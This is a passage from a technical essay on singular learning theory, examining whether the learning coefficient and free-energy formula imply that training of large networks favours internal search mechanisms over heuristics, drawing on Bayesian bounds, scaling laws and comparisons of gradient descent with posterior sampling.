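Murfet replied that it was not clear which function has the lower λ in this example. Neither does if the inputs are spread over at least five values, because each of the five coefficients then contributes 1/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴, giving λ = 5/2 for both. The constant function has the higher multiplicity, so the theory predicts a slight preference for the simpler function.

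But the general objection still holds, and Murfet accepted that suitable examples exist. One is the single-parameter model f(x) = (1 − (1 − w)³)x². At w = 0 it gives the zero function, and the loss from a small change in w grows as the square of the change, so λ = 1/2. At w = 1 it gives x², and the loss grows as the sixth power of the change, so λ = 1/6. The more complicated function, x², has the lower λ because of how the model happens to use w.

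Murfet answered that λ measures how complex something is to represent with a given model's parameters, and was never meant as an absolute measure of complexity. Murfet also distinguished the puzzle of how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the puzzle of why neural networks in particular do. Murfet thought singular learning theory comes close to resolving the first but is far from resolving the second.

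Liam Carroll, whose introduction to the theory Skalse had criticised, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with program length in practice. Skalse agreed that the example is pathological and that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagree, mostly about how much the theory explains, since Skalse regards the correlation as an extra assumption. A general correlation would be weak evidence for the claim about optimizers, because it could hold across thousands of functions and still fail for one search mechanism and the heuristics that compete with it.

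Urdshals and colleagues analyze a certain code that describes a solution and the data together. They prove that λ log n is the leading term in the code's extra length, beyond what the data would need if their true distribution were known. The code gives shorter descriptions to solutions that occupy more of the network's parameter space. A low λ therefore means a short description, but in a code that depends on the architecture.

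Murfet, replying to *Proof idea*, observed that program length in the ordinary sense usually enters the free energy through the choice of prior, and so through C rather than λ. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest total size of weights that can produce a long string is asymptotically proportional to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that string. A prior that penalises large weights could therefore favour short programs, but the advantage would not grow with more data.

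### A bound that uses description length instead of λ

The loss in the free-energy formula is measured on data like the training data, but the worry about optimizers is largely about what happens elsewhere. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound that also holds when the inputs change. It applies to a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a network's parameters and predicts labels that are 0 or 1. For any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected error on n examples is at most

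D(w*, ε) + nε + total expected error of w*

All three terms are in bits. D is a description length, equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of parameter space whose predictions match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. If one parameter setting in 2^1,000 matches, D is 1,000 bits.

The learner's total error is the negative logarithm of the average probability, over the prior, that the network gives to all the labels. Settings that match w* make up a fraction 2^(−D) of the prior, and each gives the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does. Ignoring all other settings can only lower the average probability, so the total error is at most the stated sum.

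This argument does not require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution. Suppose w* plans routes well in two towns, and the learner sees only the first town before moving to the second. If D is 20,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 bits, then over ten million examples from both towns the learner's total loss is at most 30,000 bits higher than that of w*. The bound limits only the total, so most of the excess could come just after the move, when an error matters most.

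D is stricter than the related quantity λ because it requires a match on every input, while λ describes the volume of parameters that do nearly as well on average over the training distribution. A weight that matters only in unfamiliar towns can therefore add to D without changing λ. Bushnaq leaves open whether D behaves like the volume that defines λ as ε becomes small.

The bound doesn't by itself favour search over heuristics. It holds for every w*, whatever mechanism it implements, and it limits the errors of the whole Bayesian mixture without identifying which mechanism dominates the mixture. To use the bound to support the claim about optimizers, one would have to show that a search mechanism has a small D in a realistic network.

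Bushnaq conjectures that a Bayesian learner using a neural network can predict almost as well as any program with limited time and memory, with an extra loss equal to the program's length plus a fixed amount for simulating a computer on the network. A short search program would then take little information to specify in the network, which would partly support the claim that internal search is more degenerate than a set of heuristics. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because the proof's definition of a network is loose enough to include families of polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, but proving this was harder than Bushnaq expected.

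The learning coefficient λ cannot yet be calculated directly for a search circuit. Mathematicians have worked it out for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, and for a related regression model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds upper bounds for three-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities, but these results are far from covering a search circuit that spans many layers of a transformer. Estimating λ for a search circuit and a heuristic circuit that perform the same task would be more practical, but a brief literature search found no study that does this. It is reasonable to guess that search has a lower λ when the alternative is a very large number of separate rules with little overlap. There is little reason to expect this when the heuristics are broad or redundant, or when the searcher has to keep most of them.

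## Whether the formula applies to single-pass training of very large models

Showing that a search circuit has a lower λ than the heuristics it competes with would yield a prediction about a frontier model only if the free-energy formula is accurate for a training run of that size. Frontier pretraining is mostly single-pass, so the network sees nearly every token once. A large run might train 10¹² parameters on 3×10¹³ tokens, or 30 tokens per parameter.

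### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe's theorem concerns a model with a fixed number of parameters as the amount of data grows without limit. According to Troiani and Murfet, it assumes that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the log of the ratio between the true probability and the model's probability is an analytic function of the parameters. It also requires relatively finite variance, a condition under which all the best parameter settings make the same predictions.

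The requirement that weights lie in a bounded region is harmless, since computers store weights in a finite range. The requirement of analyticity is harder to meet. A function is analytic if a power series reproduces it near every point. A network of ReLU units is not analytic because each unit has a corner at zero. Models that run only some of their parameters on each token are not analytic either, because a tiny change in the weights can switch a token from one part of the network to another. Smoothing out these corners and jumps would barely change the outputs, so the lack of analyticity probably matters little at realistic sample sizes.

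The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. Versions of the theory for dependent data exist, but they usually require a long enough stretch of the process to be representative of the whole, and natural language probably violates this too. Urdshals and colleagues instead treat each chunk of text that fills the context window as a single sample. This is reasonable for pretraining, where the data loader can feed in the chunks as if they were independent.

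If each chunk of 2,048 tokens counts as one sample, as in the workaround, 3×10¹³ tokens make about 1.5×10¹⁰ samples. A model with 30 training tokens per parameter then has nearly 70 parameters per sample. Each chunk carries far more information than a token, so this ratio doesn't by itself rule out applying the theorem, but it is an odd fit for a result about the limit where the number of samples per parameter grows without bound. Urdshals and colleagues add that the workaround covers only the pretraining loss. It doesn't explain what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or how well a model produces a long answer to a prompt, which is where one would most expect a search mechanism to be useful.

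Surely no setting of the network reproduces the true distribution of text exactly. Watanabe's later work allows for this, as long as the variance condition holds. But two solutions with the same average loss can then make different errors, so the gap between their total losses drifts at random. If their losses typically differ by 0.01 nats on a token, the gap after 3×10¹³ tokens would typically be about 55,000 nats. The general solution's λ would have to be lower by about 1,800 to make up for a deficit of that size. Dependence between tokens widens the gap further. If the same solution stayed ahead throughout each 2,048-token chunk, the typical gap would be 45 times larger, or about 2.5 million nats.

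### Thirty tokens per parameter

The remaining assumption is that n goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. For a model with 10¹² parameters, the classical upper bound of d/2 on λ allows a complexity penalty of about one nat per token in a run of 1.5×10¹³ tokens. Doubling the data raises log n only to about 31, so the penalty is at most about 1.55×10¹³ nats, or 0.52 nats per token.

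We can check this figure by working out the loss it implies for each token. The free energy equals the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each token from the ones before it. According to the theory, its excess loss on the k-th token is about λ/k, which adds up to about λ log n over n tokens. With λ = 5×10¹¹, the excess would be 0.017 nats on the last token but 500 nats on the billionth. A model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 possible tokens loses only 11.5 nats per token, and a Bayesian learner that starts from roughly uniform guesses should not do much worse.

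λ/k stays above 11.5 nats for the first 43 billion tokens. According to the leading term, the learner accumulates about 1.2×10¹³ nats of excess loss over these tokens, which is nearly four fifths of the whole penalty. Uniform guessing would have incurred at most 5×10¹¹ nats. The lower-order terms therefore have to cancel more than 10¹³ nats. They are constant in n, but they grow with the number of parameters.

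A single parameter shows where the cancellation comes from. Suppose that moving the parameter a distance w from its best value raises the loss by hw²/2, where h measures how stiff the parameter is, and that the prior is uniform over an interval of length 1. The parameter then adds

½ log n + ½ log(h/2π)

to the free energy, as long as the data confine it well within the interval. The first part is its share of λ log n, about 15.5 nats at 3×10¹³ tokens. The second part doesn't involve n, so the expansion files it under constants. For h = 1 it is −0.9 nats. For h = 10⁻¹² it is −14.7 nats, and almost nothing remains of the penalty.

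Typical values of h in a large network must be small because there are so many parameters. Suppose that giving every parameter a random value raises the loss by 10 nats per token, roughly the gap between a trained model and uniform guessing. If all 10¹² parameters were equally stiff and affected the loss independently, h would be about 2.4×10⁻¹⁰. Each parameter would then add about 3.5 nats to the free energy, compared with 15.5 from the leading term alone, and the total would be 0.12 nats per token instead of 0.52. Real networks are far less uniform, but this calculation shows that constants can remove about three quarters of the leading term in a run of this size.

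When a general solution G and a set of heuristics H have equal loss, G takes over before the end of the run only if its fixed penalty C is less than 31 nats per unit of its advantage in λ. In the uniform network, the constant is about 24 nats per unit of λ, so a penalty near this limit would not be surprising.

The constants can also reverse the ranking. In a made-up example, G constrains 60 parameters that affect every token, each with h = 1, while H constrains 100 parameters that each matter on only about one token in a trillion, so h = 10⁻¹² for each. In the limit, G has λ = 30 and H has λ = 50, so G is the simpler solution. But after 3×10¹³ tokens, G's complexity penalty is about 876 nats and H's is about 79. The posterior therefore favours the heuristics, H, by a factor of roughly e⁸⁰⁰, and G overtakes H at about 6×10³⁰ tokens.

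Convergence can be slow even in small models. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) notes that the coefficient at a finite sample size can differ from its limit, and that in a toy model with multiplicity 2 the gap closes only logarithmically. One can calculate the gap exactly for the loss w₁²w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1. Its λ is 1/2, but the slope of its free energy against log n is 1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.96). The slope is 0.44 at a million samples and only 0.47 at 3×10¹³.

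### What learning curves imply

Learning curves provide a test that doesn't require anyone to measure λ directly. If the excess loss on fresh data is λ/n, then ten times as much data should cut the excess to a tenth. Language models improve much more slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard form of a scaling law, which for data is

L(n) = L∞ + A n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and A and α come from fitting the curve. The exponent α is small in many language-model experiments.

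To reconcile the two, set λ/n equal to the measured excess. The effective λ is then A n^(1−α), which keeps growing with n whenever α is below 1:

| Exponent α | Excess loss left after ten times more data | Change in effective λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 7.9 times larger |
| 0.3 | 50% | 5.0 times larger |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times larger |
| 1 | 10% | None |

With α = 0.3, for instance, increasing the data from 10⁹ to 3×10¹³ tokens multiplies the effective λ by about 1,360. The complexity part of the free energy, which is the sum of these excess losses, would then grow as n^0.7 rather than log n.

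This growth can't continue forever in a network of fixed size, because λ cannot exceed d/2. For 10¹² parameters and 3×10¹³ tokens, that limits the excess loss to the 0.017 nats per token worked out above. If unlimited data would lower the same network's loss by a further 0.05 nats per token, the effective λ would be 1.5×10¹², three times d/2. Either the asymptotic formula would not yet apply to that run, or gradient descent would be using the data less efficiently than a Bayesian learner would.

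The exact form of the scaling law doesn't matter much here, because the effective λ grows whenever the excess loss falls more slowly than 1/n, whether or not the curve is a true power law. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, cautions that the power law may be an artefact of overly constrained fits, and that the exponent can depend on how developers preprocess the data. The estimate of L∞ is a more serious uncertainty, since the excess loss is the loss minus L∞.

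*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) suggests how both rates can be right. If the network's size stays fixed and the data grow very large, the remaining excess falls as 1/n. The λ/n prediction applies in this regime, which the paper calls variance-limited and contrasts with a resolution-limited regime. Developers who follow compute-optimal scaling deliberately avoid the variance-limited regime because it wastes computation. As *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it, they try to stay near the boundary where neither model size nor data is the overwhelming bottleneck, so when they get more data, they also build a larger network.

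The slow exponent has a possible explanation in the data. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives it for kernel regression, a simpler method in which the mathematics is tractable:

α = 2s / (2s + 1/β)

Here s measures how smooth the target function is, and β is smaller when the data contain more redundancy. With s = 1/2 and β = 1/2, the exponent α is 1/3. As β grows, α approaches 1, the rate for a fixed λ. Between these extremes, some further structure in the data is always just becoming learnable, so the number of directions that matter never reaches a fixed value.

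The free-energy formula can accommodate this if the posterior moves through a long series of solutions instead of staying with one. Suppose the best loss achievable at complexity λ exceeds L∞ by Bλ^(−γ), where B and γ are positive constants. At each n, the posterior prefers the λ that minimises

Bλ^(−γ) + λ (log n)/n

The minimum lies at a λ proportional to (n/log n)^(1/(1+γ)), and the excess loss falls roughly as n^(−γ/(1+γ)). An exponent of α = 0.3 corresponds to γ = 0.43. On this reading the formula still applies, but nearly all the crossovers go from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one, which counts against the claim about optimizers. A general mechanism could still replace a group of heuristics somewhere in the network and lower λ locally, but the overall trend is for more data to favor more complexity.

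### Vaintrob's critique

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning, argues more broadly against applying the expansion to real networks. Vaintrob accepts the theorem and agrees that, for any fixed network, it gives the right answer for Bayesian learning once n is large enough, but disputes how large n must be.

In the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee a correct prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. If that power were only one half, a network with 10¹² parameters would need e^1,000,000 samples, while a frontier run has e³¹. Vaintrob concedes that this isn't decisive alone, because many methods with terrible worst-case guarantees work well in practice. But it does mean that the theorem alone can't justify using the formula at realistic sample sizes.

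Vaintrob's next objection is that singularities are fragile. Adding a tiny term to the valley-shaped loss w₁² to get w₁² + 10⁻¹⁰w₂² turns it into an ordinary bowl and raises λ from 1/2 to 1. Almost any small change has this effect, because losses with non-trivial singularities make up a vanishing fraction of all possible losses. Real networks are full of such small discrepancies, for example when smooth units only approximate the polynomial that an idealised solution would use. Degeneracy that comes from exact symmetries of the architecture survives, but Vaintrob regards it as small compared with the degeneracy that researchers measure.

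The true λ of the perturbed loss is 1 at every sample size, but it isn't useful for describing learning until n is well above 10¹⁰. If w₂ lies between −1 and 1, the extra term changes the total loss over a million samples by at most 0.0001 nats, so the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/2. Over 3×10¹³ samples the change can reach 3,000 nats, and λ = 1 is the right description.

Vaintrob also gives two examples where, by this account, the prediction fails. One is a small network that learns to add numbers modulo p, as on a clock face with p hours. This task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Physicists have used mean-field theory, which replaces the separate effects of many interacting parts on each part with their average effect, to analyse a version trained on squared error. To first order, each neuron's weights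 are a random draw from a fixed distribution. Individual neurons can be wrong, but their errors average out over many neurons, so the output is approximately correct.

The free energy in this regime is therefore a sum of equal contributions, one per neuron, and each contribution is an integral over the distribution of weights. The free energy isn't determined by a basin around a singular point. The integral is generally not a rational number, unlike the coefficient in Watanabe's formula, which always is. According to Vaintrob, the mean-field predictions match experiments that sample from the posterior, and they hold for any n up to a value exponential in the number of neurons.

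The other example is low-rank factorisation, which approximates a large matrix W by a product of two thinner matrices. The Bayesian answer depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the singular values beyond some point are exactly zero, the loss is singular and the theory predicts the free energy for large n. The prediction also requires n to be much larger than one over the square of the smallest non-zero singular value. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studies a related fine-tuning method under the same assumption of exact zeros, taking the overall learning coefficient from the parameter settings at which the fit is perfect.

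Weight matrices from trained networks have no such gap. Vaintrob reports that most of their singular values follow a power law, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the 1,001st value is only 0.04% smaller than the 1,000th, so there is no natural cutoff. If there are 10,000 values, setting all but the largest 1,000 to zero discards 43% of the sum of the squares. Vaintrob finds that the prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, whatever cutoff is used.

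This is the more worrying example for frontier models because it starts from a property of real weight matrices. It is also less complete, as Vaintrob leaves out much of the mathematics and mentions two reasons the worry might be unfounded. The part of the spectrum that departs from the power law might matter most, or matrix factorisation might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* works through a case that should favour the theory, with a genuine singularity that nothing perturbs. A network with 128 hidden tanh units and 256 weights must output zero for every input. Setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero achieves this whatever the incoming weights are, so only 128 parameters need particular values, and λ is exactly 64.

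But the loss is a sum of squared components of the network's output, and the higher components are extremely small for any reasonable weights. A component affects the posterior only once n is large enough to make its contribution to the total loss noticeable. The number of noticeable components grows only as the square of log n, and the measured coefficient appears to follow it. The free energy then grows as the cube of log n, whereas the theory predicts growth in proportion to log n. The post describes the quadratic law as a conjecture and the sampling experiment supporting it as delicate, though the upper bound behind the law is easy to prove. The coefficient would reach 64 only at an astronomically large n. Until then, the network is more degenerate and generalises better than the theory predicts.

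### Replies and a version for finite data

There seems to be no detailed written reply to the modular addition and low-rank examples, but Murfet has answered a similar worry about finite precision. Computers store weights as discrete numbers, so with enough data the posterior would reveal the gaps between them. Murfet argues that with far less data than that, the posterior can behave as if the weights were continuous, just as smooth equations describe sound in a solid made of atoms.

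The argument carries over to fragile singularities. In the perturbed valley, λ = 1/2 is a good description for any n that is large but well below 10¹⁰, because there is a wide gap between the stiff direction and the soft one. A power-law spectrum has no such gap, so at every n some directions are just beginning to matter. Murfet's point is therefore a much better answer to the objection from small perturbations than to the low-rank example.

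Degeneracy is also exact in some settings, such as the noisy programs that Murfet and Troiani study, where it comes from the structure of the program itself. It is unknown whether a search circuit in a transformer has this kind of degeneracy.

*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post written, by its own account, without deep knowledge of the subject, objects that large models never train close to a minimum, then suggests a way around this problem. Training on random batches is noisy, and the noise hides differences in loss below a certain level. Parameter settings that differ by less than this are equivalent during training, even if their true losses differ, and similar arguments about volume might apply to these "pseudo-singularities". Nobody has yet turned the suggestion into a theorem about large networks.

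Vaintrob still considers the usual estimate of λ worth measuring, and treats it as a thermodynamic quantity, like the heat capacity of a material. The estimate depends on the chosen sample size, but on this view it is informative whether or not it reflects a singularity. Experiments that relate it to what a network has learned therefore remain good evidence, though not for the asymptotic formula.

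Some results hold for every n, not only in the limit. One is Bushnaq's bound, which uses the actual volume of matching parameters instead of λ. One can similarly replace λ log n in the free energy with −log V(1/n), where V(1/n) is the share of the prior on parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the best. The comparison between two solutions with equal loss then doesn't depend on the limiting values of λ, and approximately, the solution with the larger volume at that tolerance has the higher posterior weight.

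The estimated coefficient at a given n is the slope of the complexity penalty against log n, so the penalty is the integral of that coefficient over log n, starting from small n. Researchers would therefore have to measure the coefficient throughout training, because a single measurement at the end can rank two solutions in the wrong order. In the made-up example with 60 stiff parameters and 100 soft ones, the estimate at 3×10¹³ tokens would be about 30 for the general solution and 47 for the heuristics, which makes the heuristics look more complex. But their penalty is about 800 nats lower, because it barely grew until the last stretch of training.

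## Whether gradient descent follows the Bayesian preference

Even where the free-energy formula is accurate, it describes the Bayesian posterior, whereas large networks are trained by gradient descent. The posterior at a given n covers the whole parameter space, so a region gains probability by being large, wherever it lies. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of data. It never compares the volumes of two distant regions, so it will end up in the larger one only if something along its path leads there.

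### Training time as a stand-in for sample size

Researchers who apply the theory to real training usually assume that training step t resembles the posterior at some sample size n that grows with t, a hypothesis Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state explicitly. Carroll and colleagues appeal to an "as-yet-unknown principle" in which loss and λ play leading roles. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also calls the link between the posterior's jumps and stages of ordinary training conjectural.

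The n in this hypothesis can't simply be the number of distinct samples seen, because a network can switch between solutions several times while training on the same 1,000 examples, and those examples have only one posterior.

The best-established link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning relates the sample size n to the noise in training rather than to how long training runs. In Langevin dynamics, each update follows the gradient of the average loss L and adds random noise whose strength is set by a temperature T. In the long run, the probability of finding the network at weights w is proportional to e^(−L(w)/T). If the prior is flat, this is the posterior for a sample size of 1/T.

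Ordinary training gets its noise from the random choice of batches. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives conditions under which this noise does the same job: the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must vary slowly across parameter space. If it is also equally strong in every direction, matching the two processes gives

effective n ≈ 2B / (ηc)

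where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and c is the variance of the gradient between examples. As early as 2017, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposed using gradient descent with a constant learning rate as an approximate Bayesian sampler.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. By this formula, cutting it to a tenth makes the effective n ten times larger, so late training would resemble the posterior at a larger sample size. But this increase comes from the learning rate schedule rather than from more data. Two runs on the same 10¹³ tokens would have different effective n if they ended with different learning rates, which complicates a claim about what happens at frontier data scales.

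The equivalence also holds only for very long runs. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives it in the limit of infinite time.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows a more modest approach, treating the neighbourhood of the current weights as its own Bayesian model. Researchers can then measure λ throughout training without assuming that the training process samples from the whole posterior. However, this local description doesn't predict which distant solution the network will reach.

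### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues directly compared Bayesian learning and gradient descent in a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. Each input has one active feature with a random strength between 0 and 1, and n is the number of inputs.

To measure the Bayesian preference, they drew ten datasets at each sample size, sampled from the posterior and recorded which polygon each sample formed. The posterior switched from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 inputs. They had calculated from the free-energy formula that the switch would happen at about 600.

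The gradient descent experiments used 1,000 inputs and 4,500 training passes, in batches of 20. These runs started near four-sided solutions so that they would pass through several others. A separate set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches matched polygon solutions known from the theory. As the loss fell, the estimated λ rose, as it does in the posterior when n grows.

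The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, but it never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be very unlikely at any given step, and note that distance or a high barrier can prevent such a switch. Some runs moved from the pentagon to the variant on which the posterior never concentrates. According to the formula's two leading terms, this variant overtakes the pentagon at about 3,500 inputs, when the hexagon is already about 24 nats ahead of both.

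Chen and colleagues propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that whenever training switches between two solutions, the posterior's ranking of the two also switches at some n. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and is inconclusive for those two. The claim about optimizers depends on the converse, that training switches whenever the posterior's ranking does, and the hexagon is a counterexample. The claim also depends on a transition that lowers the estimated λ at equal loss, but all the observed transitions raised it.

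### Trained networks compared with random samples

Another way to test the correspondence is to ignore the path and compare end points. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the "volume hypothesis" that, apart from loss, the relative volume of different regions of parameter space mainly determines which networks gradient descent produces. If so, a trained network should resemble one drawn at random from all those that fit the data.

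Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues at Oxford provided the best-known early support in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 test images, for which there are about 1.3×10³⁰ possible labellings. They also drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

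The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. For the most common labellings, the probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other.

This agreement is impressive, but the experiment compares only outputs. Search and heuristics with equal loss give practically the same outputs on familiar inputs, so this experiment would not distinguish them.

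The Bayesian approximation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, explains that it requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their random initial values. A network in this regime recombines features it already has, so it probably could not build a search mechanism.

Mingard found a weaker match when a small convolutional network learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The overall scores differed by only 1.4 percentage points, but the Bayesian samples misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. In another experiment, with unusually large initial weights, individual Bayesian samples misclassified 41% of the test images and trained networks misclassified 9.8%. But the majority vote of the Bayesian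 samples agreed almost perfectly with that of the trained networks. Training had found something close to the posterior's average prediction rather than a typical sample from it.

These departures are from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which differs from a finite network's posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the conditions under which training with added noise is equivalent to sampling from the network's own posterior, so a network can learn new features and still be Bayesian.

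*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids the infinite-width approximation by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. It estimates how many weight settings reach each level of test accuracy while fitting the training images perfectly. The table compares the most common test accuracy among these settings with the average for gradient descent, for the smallest of the paper's three networks.

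| Training images | Digits, random setting | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random setting | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrank from about 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. It did not shrink at every step for every network, and 600 images is a tiny dataset, but the trend suggests that volume matters more with more data. The remaining gap might help general solutions, because gradient descent did better on new images than volume alone would predict.

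Architecture also affects whether randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a simple matrix from partial measurements, using a product of several weight matrices. It proves that randomly drawn weights that fit the measurements become no better than chance on everything else as the matrices get wider, but become perfect as the product gets deeper. Gradient descent generalised well in all the paper's experiments. Frontier models are both wide and deep, so one theorem suggests that randomly drawn weights that fit their training data would generalise poorly, and the other suggests that they would generalise well.

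### Barriers and starting points

Suppose every route between two solutions crosses a barrier where the loss is at least b nats per sample higher. By a standard result in physics, the time noisy training needs to cross it grows roughly as e^(b/T), or e^(nb) in terms of the effective n. The posterior's preference for the more degenerate of two equally accurate solutions grows only as Δλ log n.

In an earlier example, with C = 100 and Δλ = 5, the crossover came at 4.9×10⁸ samples. At that effective n, a barrier of a ten-millionth of a nat would multiply the expected time needed to cross it by e^49, or about 10²¹. More noise would make the barrier easier to cross, but it would also lower the effective n into the range where the posterior still favours the heuristics.

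*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares training with a Bayesian theory of how a copying mechanism forms. Noiseless training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, which a Bayesian learner always leaves eventually. Training agreed with the theory only when the stuck runs were discarded, which isn't an option for a developer who can train only one full-size model.

Some solutions are connected by a path along which the loss never rises. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how noise affects movement along such paths. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the minima form two crossing lines, with λ = 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and λ = 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. On the first line, w₁ can vary more freely when w₂ is small, so random motion tends to carry the network towards the crossing. This pull is inversely proportional to the distance from the crossing.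 At the crossing, the network moves onto the second line and stays there.

This mechanism could let noise alone move a network to a more degenerate solution at equal loss, as the claim about optimizers requires. But Larsson expects the process to end at the most degenerate solution the network can reach from its starting point by moving continuously through the minima. The analysis also assumes equal noise in every direction and a fixed dataset whose loss is already at its minimum, and Larsson has not proved that the process converges to the limit described. These assumptions fit single-pass training poorly, because the data keep changing and the loss is still falling.

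Training can also fail to make a switch that the formula predicts. Above a certain number of tasks, Carroll and colleagues' transformers never switched from the general solution to the more accurate memorised one, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Whether training can reach search

A large network might well have a path from heuristics to search along which the loss never rises. A search mechanism could form in units whose outgoing weights are zero, without changing the loss, and then gradually take over. But while those outgoing weights are zero, the gradient for the units' incoming weights is also zero, so only chance could assemble the mechanism. If search needed 1,000 weights, each within a particular tenth of its range, a random setting would be right with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

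Gradients are also weak when a mechanism is connected but most of its parts don't work yet. Suppose a mechanism has p parts, each with a strength wᵢ, and works only to the extent that all of them do:

loss = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_p)²

The gradient for each part is proportional to the product of all the others. If every part starts at a strength of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 2.3 units of time to bring the product to one half with two parts, 333 with five and 12.5 million with ten. But λ is 1/2 at the solution for any number of parts, because the loss constrains only their product, so λ does not reflect the difference in training time.

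Parity is a starker example. The task is to say whether an unknown set of 10 bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. There are about 1.7×10¹³ possible sets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 60 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But a guess with nine of the ten bits right predicts no better than a coin toss, so a learner that improves step by step has nothing to guide it. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) cites a proof that transformers cannot learn a version of parity, and argues that gradient descent may also miss weights that would compute a simple majority vote. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) also distinguishes what a network can express from what gradients can reach, and adds that the choice of optimizer (here, the training algorithm)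 further restricts which functions training finds.

A route planner resembles parity if its parts are useless separately. A list of possible next junctions doesn't help without a way to score them, and neither does storing several partial routes without a way to compare them. But some parts are useful before the rest are in place. A map helps to predict what comes next, and the straight-line distance to the destination already provides a good heuristic. Looking one junction ahead helps, and looking two ahead helps more. If each stage lowers the loss, gradient descent can build the planner gradually.

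Experiments on graph search suggest that this can happen. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reported that small transformers could learn to find connections in a graph if they had the right training distribution. Each layer extended the set of points known to be reachable from each point, so a transformer with only some of these layers working could already handle short routes. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither extra parameters nor writing out the steps solved the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) tracked a transformer's parameters through an idealised, continuous form of training and proved that training can arrive at graph search.

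For gradient descent to learn search, the training distribution has to include easy cases. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns multi-step problems from rewards for correct final answers. If every training problem needs a number of steps proportional to the problem's size, the transformer's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with that size. If the training data include enough simple problems, it learns efficiently. Frontier training data surely contain problems of many difficulties, so gradient descent may well be able to find search there.

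Gradient descent can build search in stages only if search lowers the loss at each stage. If heuristics already handle the easy problems, those problems provide little gradient for building search, so the gradient has to come from harder problems that the heuristics get wrong. Training would then favour search because it is more accurate. Where heuristics are as accurate as search, only noise and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can favour the simpler mechanism. Small networks do sometimes switch to a simpler mechanism in this way, which is known as grokking.

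## Experiments in which a general solution gives way to a specialised one

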